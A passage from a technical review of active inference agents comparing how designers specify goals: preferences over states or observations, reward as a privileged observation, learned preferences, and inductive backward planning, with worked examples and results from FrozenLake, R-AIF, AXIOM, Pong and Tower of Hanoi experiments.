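where P(s) plays the part of the target distribution. The entropy of the predicted observations, H[Q(o)], equals the ambiguity plus the information gain. Information gain has therefore become a cost. For the robot that may be in room 4 or room 5, this term is 0.693 for staying to take a reading and 0.199 for moving in either direction. Kenny suggests doing without expected free energy altogether, and choosing actions by minimising a single KL divergence.

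De Vries and colleagues offer a partial answer to such objections. They add the agent's preferences to its generative model, along with "epistemic priors" that favour informative plans. Minimising ordinary variational free energy on this enlarged model then minimises the average expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity, so planning and perception become instances of the same procedure. But they chose the epistemic priors in order to produce information-seeking, so the dispute over origins remains unsettled.

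Mazzaglia and colleagues take a more relaxed view, that the underlying imperative stays the same however one rearranges the terms. This holds for the two forms in the robot example, which always give the same number, but not for Kenny's formula, which can reverse an agent's attitude to information. A designer who wants an agent to explore therefore has to check which formula the software computes.

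### Preferences over states

The designer can also place the preference distribution over latent states. The risk then compares predicted states with preferred ones, and the ambiguity stays as it was:

G = KL[Q(s) ‖ P\*(s)] + E[ H[P(o | s)] ].

Suppose the robot prefers room 5 with probability 0.9 and each of the other four rooms with probability 0.025. If it knows that a move leads to the dock, the risk is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 and the total is 0.304. For rooms 2 to 4, the risk is ln(1/0.025) ≈ 3.689 and the total is 3.887. The light is no longer a goal, but it still provides evidence about which room the robot is in and affects the total through the ambiguity term.

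Preferences over states were already standard before inductive planning. The main formula in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) defines risk over states, as do the more recent formulas of De Vries and colleagues and of *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*.

The two kinds of preference are related, but not interchangeable. A preference over states always implies one over observations, because the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state:

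P\*(o) = Σₛ P(o | s) P\*(s).

The robot's preferences over rooms imply a preference of about 0.88 for "on". Deriving preferences over states from preferences over observations is not always possible. Champion and colleagues describe a world with two states and a sensor that identifies the state correctly 60% of the time. If the agent prefers one reading with probability 0.8, the matching preferences over states would have to be 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. The agent would get that reading at most 60% of the time, however it divided its time between the two states. The robot would have the same difficulty if it preferred "off" with probability 0.99, because every room produces "on" at least 5% of the time.

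An agent can still plan with a preference of this kind, as long as it uses only the formula for observations. But Champion and colleagues warn against giving one agent preferences over both observations and states without checking that they are compatible. The warning matters in practice because *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) sets out a model with preference distributions over both.

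Preferences over states and preferences over observations can give different scores even when they are compatible. Millidge and colleagues described the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but Champion and colleagues show that the version for states is an upper bound on the version for observations. With the robot's preferences over rooms, the risk at the dock is 0.105 when computed over states and 0.026 when computed over the implied preference for readings. The gap disappears if each state produces a distinct observation. Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two versions lead to different behaviour in practice. Behaviour can differ when several states produce the same reading, because only a preference over states can favour one of those states over another.

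They consider preferences over states safer on mathematical grounds, since these are always valid. But the designer has to know what the states mean. In a neural network that learns its own latent states, a single condition of the world may be spread across many numbers that nobody can interpret. Specifying a preferred observation is then often the only practical option. In environments built for reinforcement learning, designers commonly use the reward signal as that observation.

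### Hard, soft and staged goals

After choosing between states and observations, a designer must still decide how to distribute the probability. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues tested preferences over states that varied in two ways. Goals were either hard, with nearly all the probability on one state, or soft, with the probability spread out but higher for states closer to the target. With each kind of goal, agents had either the same distribution at every time step or a different one for each step, which marked out a route. Torresan and colleagues call the step-by-step version goal shaping, by analogy with reward shaping. Unlike potential-based reward shaping, it can commit the agent to one of several equally good routes.

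The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which tile they were on, but had to learn where each action led. An episode had five time steps including the start, so the agents could make four moves. With four actions available at each move, there were 4⁴ = 256 plans. Only the six plans with two moves down and two to the right, in any order, reached the goal. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

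| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hard, staged | All ten agents reached the target in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, staged | Agents learned more slowly, and some still failed in several episodes after the main learning phase |
| Soft, single | Success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, single | The same pattern, with a smaller fall but slightly fewer successes overall |

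Among the agents with a single goal, those with soft goals spent 15% of their time on the target tile and those with hard goals spent 14.2%. The maximum possible was 20%, because an agent could not reach the tile before the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to say much about which is better, but the advantage of staged goals is much clearer.

Despite that advantage, agents with staged goals learned less accurate models of the grid, because they settled on one route and had little reason to try others. Agents with a single goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing more routes might help these agents if an obstacle blocked one, but they did not test this.

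At some points in training, the agents with a single goal also gave certain failing plans better scores than any successful plan. The cause was the risk term, and a simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a hard goal gives the target tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. The risk of a time step is then 0.08 if the agent is sure it will be on the target and 4.61 if it is sure it will be on another tile, but only 1.91 if it considers all nine tiles equally likely. This is because the KL divergence from a peaked distribution is smaller for a flat distribution than for one with its peak in the wrong place.

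These values add up over the four moves of a plan:

| What the agent believes about the plan | Total risk, single hard goal | Total risk, staged hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly leads to the target by the marked route | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| It certainly misses the goal at every step | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| It could lead anywhere | 7.6 | 7.6 |

With a single goal, even a perfect plan spends three steps on tiles that the agent knows are not the target, and each step incurs the full penalty. A plan that the agent has hardly tried avoids those penalties because the agent does not know where the plan leads. Staged goals remove this problem for the marked route because every step on it matches the preference for that moment. Soft goals reduce the problem by giving some probability to tiles near the target.

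Risk goes down as the predicted states become more uncertain, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. In a random world, this can sensibly favor plans that keep many preferred states within reach. In the grid, where every action had a fixed result, the uncertainty came only from the agent's ignorance. A low risk therefore does not mean that a plan is likely to reach the goal.

Two other features of the agents reduced the harm. Because the agents had no record of their own past actions, they used variational free energy to judge how well each plan fitted what they had observed, and this counted against plans with very uncertain results. They also chose actions by Bayesian model averaging. Together, the six successful plans gave enough support to moving right or down that the agents usually moved correctly, even when the most probable plan was a failing one. When the failing plans outweighed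 the successful ones, the agents took wrong turns, which caused the falls in performance.

The error also tended to correct itself. When an agent tried an unfamiliar plan, it learned where the plan led, and the plan lost its advantage. For some agents, the probabilities of the failing plans declined after about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the risk term as having an exploratory effect, in addition to the terms meant for exploration. Hard, staged goals gave the most reliable behaviour, but only because the designer had worked out a route and written it into the preferences. That may not be feasible in a more complex environment, where the agent would have to find the route itself.

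## Reward as a privileged observation

At each time step, reinforcement learning environments usually send an agent ordinary sensor data, such as a camera image, and a number that represents the reward. The designer of an active inference agent can treat that number as a reading from one more sensor and give the agent a preference for high readings. The designer then doesn't have to write a route to the goal into the preferences, but the agent has to work out how to obtain high readings.

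### How the construction works

The designer first divides each observation into ordinary data y and a reward reading r. The generative model needs a rule for each, P(y | s) and P(r | s), and the preference distribution becomes

P\*(y, r) = P\*(y) × P\*(r).

The designer makes P\*(y) flat, so that every possible value of the ordinary data has the same probability. A flat preference adds the same constant to the score of every plan and cannot favour one over another. P\*(r), on the other hand, gives high readings much more probability than low ones. Sajid and colleagues derive it from a utility U(r), which says how good each reading is:

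P\*(r) = exp(U(r)) ÷ Σ exp(U(r′)).

Only differences in utility matter, so if one reading has a utility of 4 and another −4, the agent prefers the first by a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981.

When the agent plans, this preference gives every latent state a value. The readings depend on the state, so the pragmatic value of being in state s is

Σᵣ P(r | s) ln P\*(r).

The designer chooses P\*(r), but the agent usually has to learn P(r | s). Together, the two distributions serve much the same purpose as the reward predictors in MuZero and Dreamer.

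Suppose the robot gets a contact sensor that reads 1 at the dock in room 5 and 0 in every other room. It prefers a reading of 1 with probability 0.9 and no longer has a preference about the light. If it knows where each move leads, the contact reading adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 to its expected free energy at the dock and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 in any other room. The lamp's room is now no better than rooms 2 to 4. The designer has solved the lamp problem with a better sensor, but the robot would now have an incentive to control that sensor.

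### Privileged, precise and sparse

Friston and colleagues describe rewards in active inference as privileged observations that are usually precise but sparse. Each of these properties affects how the agent learns and plans.

Because the contact reading is *privileged*, seeing the light no longer has value in itself, but the robot can still use the light to work out where it is.

An agent can learn a lot about the state from a precise reading. A robot switched on in an unknown room saw the charging light but still could not tell whether it was in room 1 or room 5. A contact reading of 1 would resolve this uncertainty. The reward is therefore evidence about the state as well as a goal. In the POMDP of Kaelbling and colleagues, by contrast, the agent does not use the reward to update its belief.

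A *sparse* reading makes it hard to learn where the reward is. Suppose the robot knows the layout of the rooms but not which of them trigger the contact sensor. For each room, it starts by treating every reward probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The table shows how its beliefs about a room change as it repeatedly visits and finds no reward.

| Visits without a reward | Predicted probability of a reward | −E[ln P\*(r)] | Information gain about the reward rule |
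|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.570 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.753 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 2.119 | 0.035 |

The robot subtracts the last column from the one before it, and a lower result is better. Untried rooms score better in both columns. Once the robot finds the dock, the predicted probability of a reward there rises to 0.667 and the preference term falls to 0.838, well below the term for any other room.

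The preference term helps with exploration here only because the robot starts out optimistic. If the robot had initially considered reward very unlikely everywhere, the term would be close to 2.303 for every room and would barely guide it. A neural network trained on thousands of zeros may well predict such low chances everywhere, because it generalises from visited places to unvisited ones. The agent then depends on information gain to explore until it receives its first reward.

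### The FrozenLake comparison

In 2019, Sajid and colleagues compared this kind of agent with reinforcement learning on a 3 × 3 version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses ice to fetch a frisbee. The frisbee was on square 6 and a hole on square 8, or the other way round. An episode ended when the agent reached either square or after 15 steps, and the agent scored 100 for reaching the frisbee and 0 otherwise.

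The active inference agent observed its square and a reward reading that was positive, negative or neutral. A positive reading had a utility of 4 and a negative one had a utility of −4. The agent's latent state combined its location with the arrangement of the lake, which made 9 × 2 = 18 possible states. It began with an accurate model of where each move led and where the rewards were in each arrangement, so it only had to infer which arrangement it faced.

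Sajid and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning agents. Two used Q-learning. One of these took random actions 10% of the time, and the other reduced its share of random actions from 100% to zero. The third was a Bayesian agent that kept probability distributions over the transitions and rewards. It drew 50 possible worlds from them, solved each one and averaged the resulting action values. Sajid and colleagues also included an active inference agent with flat preferences over everything, including the reward. They ran each agent 200 times for 500 episodes with the frisbee in a fixed place, then did the same with the frisbee and hole changing places five times.

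| Agent | Average score, fixed frisbee | Average score, moving frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, declining exploration | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, flat preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

Finding the hole also reveals where the frisbee is, so both squares were equally informative and the agent with flat preferences found the frisbee half the time.

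When the frisbee first moved, the reinforcement learning agents needed about 40 episodes to recover, while the active inference agent needed one, because it could infer from a single unexpected score that the arrangement had changed. The Bayesian agent recovered more slowly after each further change, because it had more old evidence to outweigh. The large gap in the last column therefore comes more from the agents' models than from how they treat reward. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might have done as well.

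A second experiment, with the frisbee in a fixed place, tested the treatment of reward more directly. Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. These are average scores for 100 agents over 100 episodes:

| Reward for frisbee | Reward for hole | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 95.56 | 99.77 | 99.52 |
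| 100 | 0 | 95.32 | 99.74 | 99.50 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.94 | 44.00 |

Whenever the frisbee carried a reward, the Bayesian agent and the active inference agent behaved almost identically. When there was only a penalty for the hole, both avoided squares 6 and 8 until time ran out, because either square might contain the hole and neither offered anything they preferred. When there were no rewards at all, the Q-learning agent went round in circles and the other two kept exploring. Turning a reward into a preferred observation therefore made little difference to behaviour in this environment. Da Costa and colleagues later proved more general results about when the two approaches agree.

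Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences. Each agent began with equal counts for the three reward readings and added to the count of whichever reading it observed, so it came to prefer the readings it observed most often. If each observation added 1 to a starting count of 1, four falls into the hole would raise the preference for a negative reading from 1/3 to 5/7. Some agents came to prefer the frisbee and others the hole, depending on which they had kept encountering. When agents also had to learn how states produced observations, they explored at first, but after five episodes they went straight to the hole.

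Sajid and colleagues count a hole-seeking agent as successful by the standards of active inference, because it behaves consistently with the kind of agent it has found itself to be. An engineer who wanted the agent to reach the frisbee would call it a failure. When an agent learns its preferences, the designer does not need to specify a goal but no longer controls what the goal will be.

### Scaling up with neural networks

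A nine-square lake poses few of the problems that make sparse rewards hard to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) applied the same construction to simulated control tasks with continuous movements. One neural network learned to predict the reward reading from the state, and a group of others learned to predict the next state. The agents observed the true state of the environment, so the reward was the only thing they could not read off directly.

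The preference distribution was a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on the highest reward available in the task. The predicted reward had the same variance, so the divergence between prediction and preference was

½(r̂ − r_max)²,

where r̂ is the predicted reward and r_max the highest one. In a task that pays 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a step with no expected reward costs 0.5 and certain success costs nothing.

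This objective differs from maximising total reward. Suppose the highest reward is 10. A plan that earns 5 on each of two steps has a penalty of 12.5 + 12.5 = 25, while one that earns 10 and then 1 has a penalty of 0 + 40.5 = 40.5. The agent would choose the first plan, although its total reward is lower. A preference that rises exponentially with reward, as in the formula of Sajid and colleagues, would avoid this effect. Tschantz and colleagues regard the freedom to choose the preference's shape as an advantage, since a designer could also have an agent aim for a moderate reward. They left the effects of other shapes to future work.

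The agent minimised a variant of expected free energy called the free energy of the expected future. At each step it generated 700 sequences of 30 actions, kept the best 70, and generated new sequences similar to those. After seven rounds, it carried out the first action of the resulting plan. It estimated information gain by measuring how much its state-prediction networks disagreed about the result of an action. The agent therefore favoured movements whose results it could not yet predict well, wherever the reward was.

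In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another, and it receives a reward only at the top. The agent reached optimal performance within a single episode. A version without the information gain usually failed because it stayed in the region that random actions could reach. Both versions had the same preference for reward, so the information gain must account for the difference. The information gain gave little advantage in a second sparse-reward task, catching a ball in a cup, where Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random actions were enough to find the reward.

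The agent also did well when rewards were frequent and when there were none. On two tasks that give a simulated runner feedback at every step, it substantially outperformed soft actor-critic, a strong model-free method, after 100 episodes. In a maze without rewards, it covered more of the maze than an agent acting at random. These results are averages of only four or five runs per task.

### Learning preferences from experts

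Information gain leads an agent to unfamiliar places, but very few of the vast number of positions unfamiliar to a robot arm will open a door. *R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tackles such tasks using only camera images and a sparse reward. Designers had previously given agents a picture of the goal or written the preferences by hand. Nguyen and colleagues consider goal pictures impractical when the goal varies between episodes, and handwritten preferences impractical in realistic environments, so their agent learns its preferences from a few expert demonstrations.

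R-AIF's world model resembles Dreamer's. A second network, the preference model, predicts which latent state should come next if the agent is doing well. After every episode, the agent gives each time step a score between −1 and 1. In a successful episode, the step that reaches the goal gets the highest score, and earlier steps get progressively lower ones. In a failed episode, the scores are negative, and most negative at the end. Steps from successful demonstrations count as strongly positive. Training moves the preference model's predictions towards states with positive scores and away from states with negative ones.

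The agent then learns to choose actions that lead to a high sum, over future steps, of

r + sim(s, ŝ) − IG.

Here r is the predicted reward, and sim(s, ŝ) measures the similarity between the predicted latent state and the preferred one on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity term supplements the sparse reward with a target for every step. This resembles the staged goals of Torresan and colleagues, but nobody has to write the route by hand. Giving the agent a preferred state and letting it work out how to get there is more robust than copying an expert's actions directly, because small mistakes in copying can take a robot into situations that the expert never faced.

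The last term, IG, estimates how much the agent would learn about its model's parameters, and R-AIF penalises it. This reverses the usual role of information gain and makes the agent favour actions whose results it understands. The agent explores because of separate bonuses for varied actions and unpredictable outcomes.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent on Mountain Car, 13 Meta-World tasks and two tasks from robosuite, another collection of simulated robot tasks. Reinforcement learning agents trained on fully observed versions of the tasks provided the demonstrations, about 22 episodes for Mountain Car, 6 for Meta-World and 40 for robosuite. The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over four runs, for the nine tasks on which R-AIF and DreamerV3 differed.

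| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door (robosuite) | 100% | 0% |
| Lift a block (robosuite) | 40% | 0% |
| Push an object | 60% | 10% |
| Pull a handle | 100% | 70% |
| Pull a lever | 100% | 70% |
| Slide a plate | 100% | 80% |
| Soccer | 50% | 30% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 90% |
| Pick up and place an object | 10% | 0% |

The two had equal success rates on the other seven tasks, including 0% for disassembling an object. R-AIF also had higher average returns than two earlier active inference agents on all 16 tasks.

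R-AIF's clearest gains were on tasks where DreamerV3 rarely or never found the reward, which is where demonstrations should help most. Nguyen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as data for R-AIF, so some of its advantage probably comes from having seen successful examples. But R-AIF learned to push objects fairly well even though the expert struggled with that task, so it did more than reproduce the demonstrations. The two agents also differ in their preference model and exploration bonuses, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

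Learned preferences can also distort the original goal. The similarity term is an extra reward that is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and it can be as large as the reward for success. An agent might therefore imitate the look of a successful episode even if that takes longer. On four easy tasks that both agents mastered, R-AIF spent about one to three more steps per episode away from the goal than DreamerV3 did. This is consistent with such a distortion, but the evidence is weak because there were only four runs and the differences were small.

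### Reward in AXIOM's object-based model

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an active inference agent whose model also explains reward but uses no neural networks. The agent learns simple video games from pixels using a series of mixture models, which sort data into clusters. The first groups pixels into objects, the second sorts objects into types, and the third holds a shared set of motions, such as falling or bouncing.

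The reward is one of the variables in a fourth model, which describes recurring situations. Each of its clusters combines continuous features of an object, such as its position and its distance from the nearest other object, with discrete variables: the object's type, the type of its neighbour, the agent's action, the motion that follows and the reward. The agent finds the clusters that best match the current situation and a possible action, then uses them to predict the next motion and the reward. One cluster might represent a ball touching the paddle, followed by a bounce and a point.

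The agent adds a cluster when no existing cluster fits an event well, and periodically merges duplicate clusters. A single rare reward can therefore change its predictions immediately, whereas a neural network typically needs many small updates. A person can also inspect the clusters to see which situations the agent associates with reward.

*AXIOM* reports better results than deep reinforcement learning agents on ten games after 10,000 steps of play. Its developers designed the games for this test, using single-coloured shapes that interact only occasionally, which suits a model that assumes the world is made of objects. The developers have not yet applied it to complicated control tasks.

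### How well the description fits active inference

The description by Friston and colleagues fits the FrozenLake agent, the agents of Tschantz and colleagues, and the way AXIOM's model takes in reward. It captures only half of R-AIF, which combines a reward reading with preferred latent states. The construction is probably popular partly because standard benchmarks already supply a reward, and researchers who want to compare their agents with reinforcement learning need the same measure of success.

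Some of Friston and colleagues' simulations do not fit the description. In one, an agent learned to play Pong without reward. Missing the ball produced random sensory input, and the agent returned the ball because it avoided states with unpredictable consequences. In another, an agent in a maze preferred white squares to black ones. It observed the color of its square at every step, so the preferred observation was not sparse.

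Friston and colleagues cite two papers for their description. One of them, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* by Da Costa and colleagues, defines preferences over states, so it does not fit the description either.

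## Intended latent states and planning backwards from them

A preference over latent states helps an agent only if its plans reach far enough to include the states it prefers. When the robot in room 2 planned only two moves ahead, it had no basis for choosing, because the dock is three moves away. Inductive planning, which Friston and colleagues proposed, handles distant goals by working backwards from the intended state to find which moves lead closer to it. The agent then has to compare only its next moves, because the backward calculation has already covered the rest of the route.

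### The algorithm

The agent needs its transition probabilities, a belief about its current state, and a list that gives the intended state a 1 and every other state a 0. At each time step it follows this procedure:

1. Turn the transition probabilities into a true-or-false matrix. The entry for going from s to s′ is true if some action leads from s to s′ with a probability above a small threshold, ε.
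2. Start with a set I₀ that contains only the intended state.
3. Form I₁ by adding every state from which one move can reach I₀, then I₂ by adding every state from which one move can reach I₁, and so on.
4. Stop at the first set, Iₙ, that contains the current state. The shortest route to the intended state takes n moves.
5. Penalise every next state outside the preceding set, Iₙ₋₁, because the agent could not get from there to the intended state in the n − 1 moves that remain.

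The penalty for an action a is the probability that it leads to one of those states, times a large cost K:

H(a) = K × Σ Q(s′ | a), summed over the states s′ outside Iₙ₋₁.

The agent adds H to the expected free energy G and applies the usual softmax, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−G(a) − H(a)).

For the robot, the sets grow by one room at a time.

| Moves back from the dock | Rooms in the set |
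|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Room 2 first appears three moves back from the dock, so the robot's next room has to be 3, 4 or 5, and only moving right gets it there. From room 3 it has to reach room 4 or 5, and from room 4 it has to reach the dock.

The penalty can also keep the robot away from the lamp. Suppose the robot keeps its earlier preference for "charging light on", with a probability of 0.9, and K is 6.9, the negative natural logarithm of 0.001.

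| Next move | Leads to | G | H | Probability using G alone | Probability using G + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Room 1 (lamp) | 0.105 | 6.9 | 80% | 0.8% |
| Stay | Room 2 | 2.193 | 6.9 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Right | Room 3 | 2.193 | 0 | 10% | 99.1% |

The intended state outweighs the lamp here because K is larger than the lamp's advantage of about 2.09. If K were 1, the robot would still go left with 68% probability. A designer who combines an intended state with preferred observations therefore has to set their relative strength.

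Friston and colleagues describe the penalised states as dead ends, as some would be in a puzzle with irreversible moves, but the penalty also rules out detours. The robot can reach the dock from every room, yet the rule penalises staying in room 2 because a robot that stays there can no longer dock within three moves. Information gain still counts in G, but with a large K it can only decide between equally short routes, so a robot that would benefit from pausing to take a reading would usually move on.

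### How it differs from ordinary backward induction

The backward induction that Da Costa and colleagues describe also starts at the end of the problem, but it carries expected rewards back from each decision to the one before. The backward pass in inductive planning records only whether a route to the intended state exists, without rewards or probabilities. The agent then uses expected free energy to choose among the actions that have not been ruled out.

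Computer scientists would call the backward pass a breadth-first search from the goal, a standard way to find shortest paths. Friston and colleagues add a way to use the result as a constraint on active inference. The search takes far less computation than listing every plan. One of their agents had five possible actions and followed a route of about 20 moves through a maze. There are about 95 trillion sequences of that length, whereas the backward search needed at most 32 steps over 100 locations. However, ordinary backward induction also avoids listing sequences, and Aswin Paul and colleagues had brought such methods into active inference earlier in 2023.

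### Endpoints and constraints on the route

An agent of this kind can be given a goal in two ways. The preference distribution, which Friston and colleagues label c, covers observations and applies at every step of the route. The prior over intended states, h, covers latent states and applies only to the end of the route. Friston and colleagues describe h as the counterpart of the agent's prior belief about its initial state. Designers usually write both c and h by hand, although an agent can learn them in some kinds of problem. If h contains several intended states, the agent plans towards the one it can reach in the fewest moves.

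The two goals interact in the true-or-false matrix. When Friston and colleagues' software builds this matrix, it removes transitions into states whose observations are strongly enough dispreferred, so the backward search never uses them. A preference in c can therefore act as a mild penalty or as a prohibition, depending on its strength.

Friston and colleagues demonstrated the difference in their maze, where the agent preferred white squares to black ones and could sense only the colour of its own square. It knew how each action would change its location but not which locations were black, so it first spent 256 time steps exploring. Unvisited squares offered the most information, so it visited all of them before returning to familiar ones. The researchers then gave it a distant location as its intended state.

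With a weak preference, which made white about 2.7 times as probable as black, the agent took a short cut across a black square. With a strong preference, which made white about 55 times as probable, the planner excluded black squares and the agent took a longer route around them. If the black squares stood for places a robot must not enter, the weak preference would not have kept it out. Even the strong preference works only after the agent has learned where the black squares are, because the planner cannot exclude a danger that is missing from the model. The demonstration has only one route for each setting, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how reliably it works.

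### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues use the penalty H to complete a classification of behaviour.

| Label | How the agent selects actions | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds to its present state without predicting what it will sense | Thermostats, Q-learning |
| Sentient | It predicts what it will sense and minimises G | Possibly insects |
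| Intentional | It minimises G + H, where H depends on an intended latent state | Possibly mammals |

The word "sentient" was already controversial. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues used it to describe neurons that appeared to learn Pong, and in 2023 Fuat Balci and colleagues disputed that description in the journal *Neuron*. Kagan and Friston, who worked on both the original report and the later simulations, responded with their co-authors by defining "sentient" in terms of planning. They leave open whether subjective experience could be treated mathematically in a similar way.

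The definition makes the claim testable but also easy to satisfy. The robot that prefers to see its charging light would qualify as sentient if it planned by expected free energy. Critics can still object to using a word associated with feeling for this kind of planning. The abstract of the 2025 journal version makes a more cautious claim about the neurons, that they changed their activity in ways that improved their play, but it keeps all three labels.

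"Intentional" is also a technical term. Friston and colleagues say that, by this definition, a baby could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of latent states, and neither could a neural network that nobody can interpret. The label therefore depends on how an agent represents its goal as well as on what it does. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues plans, but it would not clearly qualify. Other researchers in active inference use "intention" differently. In *Flexible intentions*, Priorelli and Stoianov (2023) use it to mean a motor plan that an agent computes from its belief about a target, such as an object within reach of its arm.

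### Pong

The main simulation imitates the experiment with neurons. A ball bounces around a 5 × 6 board, and the agent can move a one-square-wide paddle along the bottom. The agent has 30 on-off sensors, one for each square.

The agent's model contained a loop of 40 latent states that followed one another in a fixed order, and a second set of states that the agent could change by moving left, moving right or staying still. At the start, the agent did not know what it would observe in any combination of these states, or that the second set had anything to do with a paddle. It learned this over 512 time steps, or about two minutes of play.

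The first version had no intended states and returned the ball only to avoid the random readings that followed a miss. It missed every ball until about step 150 and then produced rallies of one to seven hits. Because it looked just one step ahead, it could act to avoid a miss only when the miss was imminent. On a wider, lower board of 8 × 4 squares, the ball came back sooner and could travel further sideways. Learning took about twice as long, and the rallies lasted only one to four hits.

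Friston and colleagues then marked the latent states in which the paddle met the ball as intended states. On the 8 × 4 board, this agent managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three. It could begin moving the paddle well before the ball arrived.

The improvement is plausible, but the comparison has gaps. Friston and colleagues show one run for each condition. They report only two minutes of play for the agent without intended states, so there is no equivalent result to compare with the fluent play at three minutes. The intended states also changed two things at once. They gave the agent the goal of hitting the ball, where previously it had only avoided unpredictable readings, and they allowed it to plan over many steps instead of one. Friston and colleagues attribute the short rallies largely to shallow planning. If they are right, an agent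 that looked further ahead might have played well without intended states, but they did not test one.

They also suggest that the neurons in the dish were sentient but not intentional, since they never played as fluently as the agent with intended states. Their less fluent play is weak evidence about how they select their actions, because a culture could plan towards a goal and still play badly, for example if its sensory signals were too poor or it had too little time to learn.

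### The Tower of Hanoi

The clearest numerical result comes from a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about rearranging objects one move at a time. This version had four coloured balls on three towers, which allow 360 arrangements, and the agent had to turn one arrangement into another. It could see whether each of the 12 positions was empty or held a ball, and the colour of each ball. It had already learned which rearrangements were possible.

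Friston and colleagues gave two agents the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves for each. One agent preferred observations that matched the target arrangement, while the other had the target as its intended state. Both evaluated only their next move by expected free energy.

The agent with preferred observations solved only the problems that needed four moves or fewer. The agent with an intended state solved all 100 problems, including those that needed eight moves or more. All the trials ran in less than 10 seconds, and the backward search could cover 64 moves within milliseconds.

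The first agent preferred arrangements that partly matched the target over ones that did not, so it could make some progress without planning ahead. This explains how it solved problems of up to four moves. It probably failed on harder ones because a solution can require moving a ball out of its correct position to free another, which temporarily worsens the match.

The result is strong evidence for planning backwards, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of specifying a goal as a latent state. The 12 visible positions reveal the whole arrangement, so each latent state has a distinct observation, and "see the target arrangement" and "be in the target state" are the same goal in this puzzle. The difference in success must therefore come mainly from the backward search, which only one agent had. A fairer test of whether to specify the goal as a latent state or an observation would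 have given both agents the backward search, or neither.

Friston and colleagues did not run a reinforcement learning agent on Pong, the maze or the Tower of Hanoi. Their claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour therefore rests on how they define the terms. A reward-maximising planner with the same model could also work backwards through the 360 arrangements of the Tower of Hanoi.

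### Precise goals and known transitions

Inductive planning assumes that the designer can state the goal exactly and that the agent knows which transitions are possible. Friston and colleagues acknowledge and defend both assumptions. They argue that an intention must specify its outcome fairly precisely to count as an intention. They also argue that agents which minimise expected free energy while learning will tend to acquire precise models, because such models make states and observations informative about each other.

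The second defence works best in a predictable world. Learning cannot make a random transition certain, and the true-or-false matrix omits the difference between likely and unlikely transitions. For example, a lift in room 2 might take the robot straight to the dock one time in five and otherwise drop it in room 1. If the threshold ε is 0.1, the matrix records the lift as a route to the dock. Room 2 then appears to be one move from the goal, so the planner favours the lift over walking. A robot that took the lift whenever it could would need an average of nine moves to dock, whereas walking takes three.

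A reward-maximising robot with γ = 0.9 would walk, because trying the lift is worth about 0.72 and walking is worth 0.81. Raising ε above 0.2 would also solve the problem, but the planner would then ignore the lift even if it were the only way to the dock.

A different difficulty arises when the agent is unsure of its current state. It then adds up its probabilities for the states in each set and stops at the first set where the total reaches its maximum. Suppose a robot is 99% sure it is in room 4 but gives room 1 a probability of 1%. The total reaches its maximum only when the set includes room 1, four moves back from the dock. The robot then penalises only next rooms from which it could not dock in three further moves. Room 3 is close enough to avoid the penalty, so the penalty for moving left or staying falls from 6.9 to 0.07. A 1% doubt thus removes nearly all the guidance, at least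 under the rule as Friston and colleagues state it. Software could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities.

Even an agent with an excellent model may not know its goal. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues simulate an agent that has learned how a game works but not what counts as a correct response. The game has three balls, and the agent must look at a ball to see its colour. It considers several hypotheses about which latent states lead to success, and chooses the observations that will best distinguish between them. The agent could not use inductive planning to choose a response until it had found the rule, because it would have no intended state to plan backwards from.

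### Using rewards to find the intended states

Marking the right latent states by hand is feasible in a puzzle with 360 arrangements, but harder when an agent learns its states from video. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) used rewards to identify the right states. Their agent builds a renormalising generative model, a hierarchy in which each level summarises groups of states and short sequences from the level below. At the top, a single latent state represents an event that lasts several time steps, such as a ball travelling towards a paddle.

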